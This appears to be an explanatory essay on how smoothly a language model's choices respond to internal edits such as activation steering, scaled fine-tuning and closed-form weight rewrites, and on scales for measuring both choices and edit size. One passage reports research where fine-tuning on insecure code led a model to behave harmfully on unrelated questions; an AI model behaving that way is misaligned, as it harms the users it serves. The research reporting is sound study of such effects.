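# How smoothly an AI model's choices follow edits to its internals

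## What is edited, what is chosen, and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations, determine what it writes. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the network computes new activations for every input. An edit is a deliberate change to either set. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can make one, for example to correct an outdated fact or to find out what some part of the network does.

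An edit can also change which option the model chooses. As the edit grows, the choices sometimes shift gradually and sometimes seem to switch all at once. Telling these cases apart requires being clear about what changes inside the model and what counts as a choice.

### From a prompt to a choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026) illustrate the method with a portfolio problem in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model must reply with only A or B, and the prompt ends just before the letter, so the next thing the model writes is its choice.

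The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that make up its fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. This vector starts off the residual stream, which is the vector that a transformer (the standard design for language models) carries from layer to layer for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no computing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the streams of other tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token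 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream after layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output).

The choice depends on one vector alone, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. Whatever the network has worked out about returns and risks must be in that vector by then. The model rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score, its logit. The softmax function converts these logits u into probabilities:

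P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the temperature, a sampling setting that whoever runs the model can change. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a little probability always goes to tokens other than A and B. The odds between the two letters do not depend on that remainder, because the sum cancels:

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ).

The difference u_A − u_B is the logit gap. Suppose it is −1, which favours B, the riskier portfolio. At temperature 1, the model then answers B in about 73% of the replies that name either letter. Halving the temperature raises this share to 88%, and doubling it lowers the share to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, however small the gap. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is the same as the random utility model that economists use for human choices, so the logits can serve as a utility index.

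A choice here means that the model puts more probability on one label than on another. A ranking that a researcher infers from many such choices is a revealed preference, as distinct from anything the model writes about its own tastes. A one-token answer also leaves no room for written deliberation. Buchanan and Foster compare it to fast, associative human judgement. A model that reasons for several pages first might choose a different label.

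### Three kinds of edit

Steering changes the activations. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

h → h + αv,

where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A strength of zero leaves the model as it was, and a negative one pushes the opposite way. To build v, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, for instance safe and malicious requests about code, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract one average from the other. They must also decide where to add the vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at every token of the prompt and the reply. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, have the model choose between two tasks,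 and they add the vector on the tokens that describe one task while subtracting it on the tokens that describe the other.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. It continues training on a chosen set of examples and moves each weight matrix W to some W + ΔW. Since ΔW is itself a matrix, a researcher can scale it after training:

W → W + λΔW.

Setting λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one, while values in between give models that no training run produced. The dose of fine-tuning can therefore be either the number of training steps or the factor λ, and the two need not give the same intermediate models.

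Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change ΔW = BA. These letters don't refer to the two portfolios. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a square matrix can be 12,288 entries wide and hold about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 LoRA update to such a matrix uses fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so training begins with an edit of size zero.

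The third kind of edit rewrites a single matrix by formula. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it under the name ROME. They treat one matrix inside a middle-layer MLP as a memory: a certain input vector k stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the matrix's output carries what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they first search for an output y that would lead the model to answer "Paris". They then set

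W → W + a(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with a = (y − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly y, so the new fact is in place. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which inputs the matrix usually receives, and including it makes this the solution that disturbs the other stored associations least. For any other input x, the output still shifts by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, a single number, multiplied by a, so the edit affects other subjects in proportion to their overlap with the Space Needle's key. Only the last step is "closed form", since finding y takes a separate optimisation. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe successors that use similar formulas to write thousands of facts.

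These edits look unlike one another, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and fine-tuning into one expression. A linear layer turns its input h into Wh + b, where b is a constant vector called the bias. With W + mΔW and b + mΔb in their place, the output moves by

m(ΔWh + Δb).

Steering changes only b, so it adds the same displacement for every input. A change to W adds a displacement that depends on the input, so it can be large on one prompt and negligible on the next. The ROME update fits the same formula, with a ΔW of rank one. A researcher can scale any of these edits continuously by varying the multiplier m, and it would make little sense to ask about smoothness otherwise.

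A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and acts only while the code that adds it is running, so removing that code restores the original model. Fine-tuning and closed-form edits change the weights themselves and are present in every copy of the model. However, Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps the LoRA matrices can subtract BA and recover the original weights. Developers can also write steering into the weights permanently, because a steering vector amounts to a change of bias. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five models and then fine-tuned them in the ordinary way. The steered behaviour partly wore off, although the later training had reversed only 0.4% of the weight change on average, so the effect of an edit on behaviour can fade even when the edit remains in the weights.

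### The question as a map

For a fixed model and a fixed prompt with two options, each edit e produces a logit gap g(e), which softmax turns into a probability of choosing A. The question is how fast this output can change as the edit changes. If the edit's direction is fixed and only its dose varies, the answer is a response curve, which plots the measured behaviour against the dose. The curve may rise steadily, like the light from a lamp on a dimmer, or stay flat and then jump, as if the lamp were on a switch.

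Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the output matrix maps the steered vector directly to the logits. If w_A and w_B are the rows of that matrix for the two letters, steering along v with strength α changes the logit gap by α(w_A − w_B)·v. This change is linear in α, and its slope can be calculated from the weights without running an experiment. Real edits enter much earlier. Ong and colleagues steer one of their models at layer 16 of 34, and every later layer transforms the disturbance before it reaches the logits. Attention patterns can shift, MLP units can switch on or off, and the rescaling steps shrink or stretch what passes through them. Any of these effects may make the change in the logit gap nonlinear.

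The way choices are measured can make a small internal change look like a jump. If an edit moves the logit gap from −0.2 to +0.2, the probability of A rises from 45% to 55% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the same edit takes the model from never choosing A to always choosing it.

"How fast can it change" is also a stronger question than "how fast did it change in this experiment". An experiment usually measures a local slope, the change in behaviour per unit of edit around one starting point and in one direction. A guarantee would need a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on that rate over all the edits being considered. This bound can be far higher than the measured slope, because the rate varies greatly with direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed the directions in which small changes to a steering vector change a model's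 behaviour most. Steering along them pushed behaviour the wrong way on at least 53% of inputs in every condition they tested.

### Why the answer matters

A developer who plans to steer a model would like to test it at a low strength, measure the effect and extrapolate to higher strengths. Ong and colleagues provide some support for this approach. In three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), they applied each steering vector at five strengths, fitted straight lines to the resulting scores on 67 behaviours, and found only minor departures from the lines. They had first restricted the strengths to a range in which the model still wrote intact text, so the finding covers only that range. *RealControlBench* (2026) derives theoretical bounds on how the straight-line approximation worsens as the strength increases. A small trial is therefore informative only within certain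 limits, and a developer can't determine those limits from the trial itself.

A small fine-tuning edit might change a model far more than intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved harmfully on questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked this effect during training. In one run on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, alignment scores held steady until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect consistently. Fine-tuning can also be precise. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

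Researchers who study the inside of models use steering as evidence about what a representation does. If a direction in the residual stream encodes how much a model favours a task, pushing along it should change which task the model picks. Gilg and colleagues found such a direction in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. An edit of at most 6% of the stream's typical length moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while an edit of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Without that control, the result might show only that the model is easy to disturb.

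A weak response is harder to interpret. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at equal disturbance to the model's other output. Steering near the direction along which a simple classifier best detects truthfulness had only 13–27% of the effect of the usual difference-of-averages vector in a LLaMA and a Qwen model, and 61–72% in a Gemma model. A model can evidently hold information along a direction and still respond weakly to steering along it.

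Few studies have directly measured how an edit changes a model's choices between options, and those few are recent. The steering result of Gilg and colleagues comes from one model, and the risk-aversion result of Buchanan and Foster from another. There is even less evidence on closed-form edits. *CounterMoral* (2026) tries them on moral judgements instead of facts, mainly in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, with a smaller test on Llama-2-7b. Most of this work uses open-weight models because outsiders cannot edit a closed model's internals or read its full logits. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, could study representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed commercial model, because they work at Anthropic, which makes it.

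Most of the evidence on this question is therefore indirect, such as grades that a second model gives to free text or the accuracy of recalled facts, and it should be labeled as indirect wherever it is used in place of data on choices. The average grade over many long answers can rise gradually while individual decisions flip, and a forced choice can flip after a change in the logits too small for any grader to detect.

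## Putting a model's choices on a scale

Whether a response curve climbs steadily or jumps depends partly on what a researcher plots on its vertical axis. The simplest measure is the option the model picks. Other measures are the probability of that pick, the gap between the options' logits, a utility or rating fitted to many choices, and an index of how well the choices agree with one another.

### What each scale does to a steady push

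Suppose that an edit raises the logit gap between A and B by 2 with every unit of dose, starting from −5.

| Dose | Logit gap | P(A) at temperature 1 | P(A) at temperature 0.25 | Pick at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | B |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | under 0.1% | B |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 1.8% | B |
| 3 | +1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | A |
| 4 | +3 | 95.3% | over 99.9% | A |
| 5 | +5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | A |

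The logit gap rises steadily with the dose, but the pick has only two possible values and switches between doses 2 and 3. The probability P follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Its slope with respect to the gap is P(1 − P)/τ, where τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, the slope peaks at 0.25 when the two options are equally likely and falls to about 0.01 when P reaches 99%. An edit with a constant effect on the gap therefore seems about 25 times stronger when P is near 50% than when it is near 99%. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes the peak slope four times as steep and brings the curve close to a step.

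The logit gap has no maximum and no threshold at which it must jump, so any bend or jump as the dose grows comes from the network, not from the conversion to probabilities. This makes it the best scale for measuring how smoothly an edit acts. It is a poorer guide to what users will notice. A rise from 8 to 12 is a large internal change, but it moves the probability only from 99.97% to 99.999%. The gap also leaves out every token except the two labels. In the portfolio task from the previous section, Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. An edit could raise that share to nine tenths without changing the gap between A and B.

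Researchers who cannot read a model's logits have to estimate probabilities from repeated answers, which makes values near the ends of the scale even harder to tell apart. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked most of their questions ten times at temperature 1. A model with a 98% probability of choosing A (a logit gap of about 4) gives ten As in a row about 82% of the time, and a model with a 99.9% probability (a gap of about 7) almost always does, so the two can produce identical data.

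### Logits as utilities

The proof that softmax is equivalent to the economists' random utility model also shows what temperature does. In that model, an agent attaches a fixed utility uᵢ to each option i, adds a random shock, and takes the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

The shocks ε are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Option i wins if every other shock εⱼ is smaller than (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ. For a given εᵢ, the chance of this is the product of the separate probabilities. Buchanan and Foster average that product over all values of εᵢ and substitute t = e^(−εᵢ), which leaves

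P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula. The logits therefore correspond to the fixed utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

Economists who study people have to infer the fixed part, u, from choices, and the result depends on the distribution they assume for the shocks. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read u directly from a single run, and the only noise comes from sampling at the chosen temperature. An edit changes u but not the temperature. A researcher who sees only the choices can't tell a change in one from a change in the other, because doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature.

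The equivalence is an identity, so it holds for any network with a softmax output, even one with random weights. It does not show that a model has stable preferences. For example, the logit could be higher for whichever portfolio comes first in the prompt.

### Six tests of stability

Buchanan and Foster looked for such instability in twelve models, all answering without prior reasoning. Seven were open-weight models, whose logits they read. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose probabilities they estimated mostly from repeated answers. The portfolios came from a grid of 170 combinations, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each test has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect:

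- Completeness is the share of probability on the labels the prompt offers.
- Reflexivity is the evenness of the split when A and B are the same portfolio.
- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity requires that a model which favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c.
- Continuity requires a point of indifference on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one.
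- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the prompt adds a third that is worse than both.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000. The other results in the table varied far more. The last column gives κ, which is how many logits the gap moves per unit of utility, where one unit is one percentage point of expected return.

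| Model | Reflexivity | IIA | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
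| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

The continuity test starts from three portfolios that a model ranks a over b over c. It blends c into a in increasing amounts and compares each blend with b. A model passes if it prefers b to some of the blends and prefers other blends to b. A model whose log odds jumped from −5 to +5 between two neighbouring blends would also pass, so the perfect scores don't show that choices change smoothly. The test also changes only the options in the prompt and leaves the model's internals untouched, so the result is no evidence about edits to them.

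The IIA scores show roughly how far logit gaps move without any edit to the model. The score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log odds after the third portfolio appears. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 implies an average change of at least 2.7, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 94–6. An edit that moved the same gap by 1 would have less effect than adding an irrelevant line to the prompt does on average.

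This score also depends on the scale of the logits. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical versions of Llama 3.1 8B with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and IIA fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496. Larger logits magnify every discrepancy, which explains part of the fall. But quadrupling the logits can at most quadruple the score's shortfall from 1, which would leave the score near 0.79. The models with larger logits were also less stable in their relative preferences.

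Differences in κ matter just as much when comparing edits across models. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences by the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The logit gap is then κ(V_A − V_B). All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Take the earlier choice between A, with a 5% return and 10% standard deviation, and B, with 12% and 20%. The fitted values favour B in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4, but the gap is −0.12 in Llama and −7.6 in Gemma. Now let an edit add 1 to each gap. Llama goes from choosing A 47% of the time to 71%, and its top choice flips. Gemma still chooses A in about one reply in 700. Anyone who counted picks would call the first model fragile and the second robust, although the edit moved both logit gaps equally.

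β is a ratio of two slopes, so it stays the same when every logit doubles. It is less stable when the prompt is reworded. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a paraphrase, and 0.0002 when the prompt listed the same numbers in a compact format. Any shift in β after an edit needs to be compared with these differences.

### Utilities fitted from many choices

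Most outcomes have no return or standard deviation from which to build a formula. Researchers then assign each outcome its own utility and look for the values that best reproduce a large set of pairwise choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", with 18 open-weight and 5 closed models. They used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

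P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic curve and gives each outcome one score s:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(y) − s(x))).

This is softmax with two options. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

A utility function fits a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When choices are this consistent, a fitted utility summarises hundreds of them in one number per outcome, so an edit that shifts many choices slightly becomes visible.

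The utilities fitted to a model's choices have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every utility changes no choice, so forced choices can't reveal an edit that made a model value everything more by the same amount. In Thurstone's model, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor changes nothing either. Bradley–Terry fixes the unit by fixing the amount of noise, so a change in noise appears as a change in the scores. Suppose that three outcomes have scores of 0, 1 and 3 before an edit and 0, 0.5 and 1.5 afterwards. The model now picks the third over the first 82% of the time instead of 95%. It may care less about the difference, but a higher temperature would have produced the same data. Scores of 0, 2 and 3 would show a different kind of change, because the middle outcome would have moved closer to the top one while the gap between top and bottom stayed the same.

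Fixing the values of two outcomes as anchors distinguishes a change in randomness from a change in preference. If a researcher sets the first outcome to 0 and the third to 1 in every fit, the middle outcome is at 0.33 both before the edit and after the change in randomness, but at 0.67 after the change in preference. The edit must leave the model's valuation of the anchors unchanged, or a shift in the anchors will look like a shift in the other outcomes. Researchers can also compare points of indifference, such as the sum of money that a model values exactly as much as a car, because these do not depend on the unit of utility.

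Correlations between two sets of utilities also ignore the unit, so doubling every value in one set leaves the correlation unchanged. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities fitted at different temperatures. This confirms that temperature leaves the order and relative spacing of the utilities almost unchanged, but not that it leaves their overall scale unchanged.

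### Consistency is not closeness

Economists have an older test of rational choice that needs no assumption about noise. An agent with a fixed income buys a bundle of goods at each of several sets of prices. If it buys x when it could have afforded y, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If y cost less than x, the preference is strict. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that when a chain of such comparisons ranks x at least as high as y, the agent does not also reveal a strict preference for y over x. By Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this theorem as a basis for testing language models.

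The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) turns this pass-or-fail test into a number. It multiplies every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1 and counts only the alternatives that still fit within the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

An agent has an income of 10 and faces two sets of prices, (1, 2) and (2, 1). If it buys (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, it spends 10 each time. Either bundle would have cost 14 at the other prices, so the choices don't show which one the agent prefers, and the CCEI is 1. If it instead buys (2, 4) and then (4, 2), it also spends 10 each time, but each bundle would have cost only 8 at the other prices. The choices then imply that the agent strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

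Now suppose that a model always spends 80% of its income on the first good, and that an edit makes it spend 20% instead.

| Choices | At prices (1, 2) | At prices (2, 1) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (8, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 |
| After the edit | (2, 4) | (1, 8) | 1 |
| First after, second before | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 0.8 |
| First before, second after | (8, 1) | (1, 8) | 1 |

The edit has almost reversed the model's tastes, but the CCEI is 1 both before and after because each set of choices fits some stable utility function. When choices from both versions are pooled, the change shows up in one combination but not in the other. The CCEI can therefore stay flat across doses however much the model's preferences change.

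A lower CCEI also does not indicate a larger change. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines two shoppers who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows the second set in one period out of ten and Bob follows it in every other period, but both score 0.8. In another example, the distance between the two sets of tastes grows from 1 to about 1.28 while the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.48, so the less stable agent looks more rational. Echenique also rejects the common reading of 0.8 as "20% of income wasted".

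Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a clear meaning. A CCEI of 0.95 means that, for some utility function, every chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5% cheaper. Echenique accepts that wording, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The index measures how nearly one utility function fits the choices, and neither side treats it as a distance between two utility functions. Andrews points out a technical flaw, which is that the CCEI can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

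The index also depends on how the choices are presented. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different prices, and repeated this 100 times in each of four settings. The average CCEI was 0.997 or higher in every setting, above that of human subjects on the same tasks. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to choose from a menu of eleven fixed options, they fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old and the exact figures may not carry over to newer models, but they show that rewording the prompt alone can lower the index by 0.3.

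Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method that measures how close two sets of preferences are. He gave 39 models 161 rounds of constrained choices on five moral questions and compared their consistency with that of randomised answers. Seven models passed at the 5% level, where about two would be expected to pass by chance. He then mixed random subsets of the seven models' answers 500 times, sorted each mixture into groups that satisfy GARP, and counted how often two models landed in the same group. Pairs of models did so between 24% and 48% of the time, so the overlap in preferences varied even among models that had passed the consistency test. The same procedure could compare a model with its edited version.

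### When the order of the options decides

The near-zero reflexivity scores mean that many models, faced with two identical portfolios, almost always pick the same label. This bias affects ordinary choices too. Let c be the logit advantage an option gets from its content, and b the advantage of label A. A's logit minus B's is b + c when that option comes first and b − c when it comes second. Half the difference between these two values is c, and half their sum is b. Buchanan and Foster use this correction, which works as long as the bias is the same in both orders.

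If b is larger than c in size, the model picks the same label in both orders at temperature zero. This should happen mainly when the options are close in value, and it did in the seven open-weight models. The model chose the same label both times in none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those with equal fitted utility. When Buchanan and Foster had four models reason before answering, the estimated size of the bias grew in all four.

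Mazeika and colleagues interpret giving the same label in both orders as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car came first, but it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 case into a 50–50 split, and across a wide range of models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. The arithmetic above suggests that the model may still have a preference, but one too weak to overcome the label bias.

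Suppose an edit steadily raises the preference c from well below −b to well above b, where b is a positive order bias. The logit gap changes smoothly in each order, but the share of picks at temperature zero, averaged over both orders, jumps from 0 to one half and later from one half to 1. A researcher could mistake these three levels for three distinct states of the model. Testing only one order carries a different risk, because an edit that changes only b can flip the pick without changing the preference.

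### Stated and revealed preferences

A ranking also depends on the kind of question used to produce it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, each model chose which of two values should take priority in general. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 detailed dilemmas. Each choice of action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the other action. They calculated each value's Elo rating from these wins and losses.

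When the models had to choose an option in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and dropped those replies, although the model's choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

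Models gave neutral replies to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions, so forced choice had ranked values using many comparisons on which the models would otherwise have taken no side. All the answers were generated at temperature zero, which hides how close each decision was, and converting Elo ratings into ranks from 1 to 16 removes the distances between values. A tiny change in ratings can therefore swap two nearly equal values, and a large one can leave the ranking as it was if no value overtakes another.

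Abstract or forced answers also only partly predict what a model does when it can write freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60% of the time. An edit that shifts a forced-choice utility may therefore affect open answers less, or differently. Where neutral replies are allowed and then discarded, an edit that only made a model more willing to take sides would change which comparisons count, and the ranking could change even if every underlying preference stayed the same.

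## Putting the size of an edit on a scale

A response curve needs a unit on its horizontal axis as well. Sensitivity is the change in behaviour divided by the size of the edit, so it has no meaning until that size has a unit. Suppose one steering vector has length 8 and raises the logit gap by 2 at strength 1, while another has length 1 and needs strength 8 to do the same. Per unit of strength, the model is eight times as sensitive to the first vector, even though both edits move the residual stream equally far.

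### Strength and relative length

The simplest unit is the raw strength α, the number that multiplies the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit straight line through the average logit gap at several values of α. This slope works well for comparing doses of one vector at one layer, but poorly for comparing vectors, because each vector is a raw difference between two averages, and its length varies with the prompts and the layer. Doubling a vector's length doubles the slope, even though the same edits can still be made at half the strength.

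Dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the residual stream removes this problem. A shift of length 10 is large in a stream of length 50 and small in one of length 500, so relative length allows rough comparisons between layers and between models. Gilg and colleagues reversed a model's choice of task with an edit of at most 6% on this scale.

In most current models, each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before processing it, so the angle by which an edit turns the stream matters more than how far it moves the stream. This angle is not proportional to the edit's relative length. Adding a vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 3.4 degrees at a relative length of 6%, by 45 degrees at 100%, and by only another 18 degrees at 200%. A response curve can therefore flatten at high strengths for purely geometric reasons. Relative length also ignores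 direction, so it is the same for an effective steering vector and an inert random vector of equal length.

### Weight changes and training steps

The usual measure of size for fine-tuning and closed-form edits is the Frobenius norm of the weight change ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used it on a robot-control model built around a 7-billion-weight language model. Their evidence about choices is indirect because they measured how high a simulated arm carries objects. They trained small adapters with between 8 and 384 adjustable numbers by either reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and moves towards the best ones. The evolutionary updates had a larger average norm, 186 against 138, so size alone could explain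 part of any difference in behaviour between the two methods.

Tcheng and Zhu removed that difference by scaling every update to a norm of 85, but the effects still differed. According to their fitted curves, going from 32 to 384 adjustable numbers multiplied the gain in carrying height by about 3.6 with reinforcement learning and 1.8 with evolutionary search. Two weight changes of equal norm can therefore have quite different effects, because they point in different directions. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

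A weight change can have a large norm and no effect on the model's output. In the MLPs of Llama and similar models, the input to one matrix (the down-projection) is proportional to another matrix (the up-projection). Doubling every entry of the up-projection and halving every entry of the down-projection therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the norm of this edit is larger than the norm of the whole up-projection. The rescaling also distorts how later edits are measured. A change to the down-projection now has the same effect at half the size, so the model appears twice as sensitive to it, even though the model computes the same function. Dividing the norm of a change by the norm of the matrix corrects this distortion, but it still assigns a large size to the rescaling itself.

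The number of training steps is easy to record and useful for comparing checkpoints from one run, but it does not measure how far the weights have moved, because the distance per step depends on the learning rate. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Tcheng and Zhu, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value. Under such a schedule, behaviour can level off towards the end simply because the weights have nearly stopped moving. Similarly, when Schreiber and Goldstein saw alignment scores fall sharply partway through training, the weights could have moved unusually fast, or the behaviour could have responded sharply to steady movement. A plot against training steps alone can't distinguish the two.

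### The change in the output distribution

Steering, fine-tuning and closed-form edits all act on behaviour by changing the probabilities of the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that change directly. If p is the distribution before the edit and q the distribution after it,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)).

KL divergence is the average drop in log probability for the tokens that the unedited model would write. It is measured in nats and is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so the rescaling of the MLP matrices has size zero, as it should. KL also measures steering vectors and fine-tunes in the same unit, which relative length and the Frobenius norm cannot do.

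For small edits, KL has a simple form. Let s be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and wᵢ the row of the output matrix for token i. Then

ln p(i) = wᵢ·s − A(s), where A(s) = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·s).

If an edit moves s to s + Δ, substituting this expression into the definition of KL gives

KL = A(s + Δ) − A(s) − w̄·Δ,

where w̄ = Σᵢ p(i)wᵢ is the average row. The gradient of A is exactly w̄, so the first-order terms cancel when A(s + Δ) is expanded as a Taylor series. The second derivative of A is the matrix

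H = Σᵢ p(i)(wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ,

which statisticians call the Fisher information. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ,

with an error that shrinks as the cube of Δ. The product ΔᵀHΔ also has a plain meaning, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). It is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. An edit that raises every logit equally has zero variance and changes nothing.

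With two options, where A has probability P, the variance is P(1 − P) times the square of the change in the logit gap. The table compares the formula with the exact KL.

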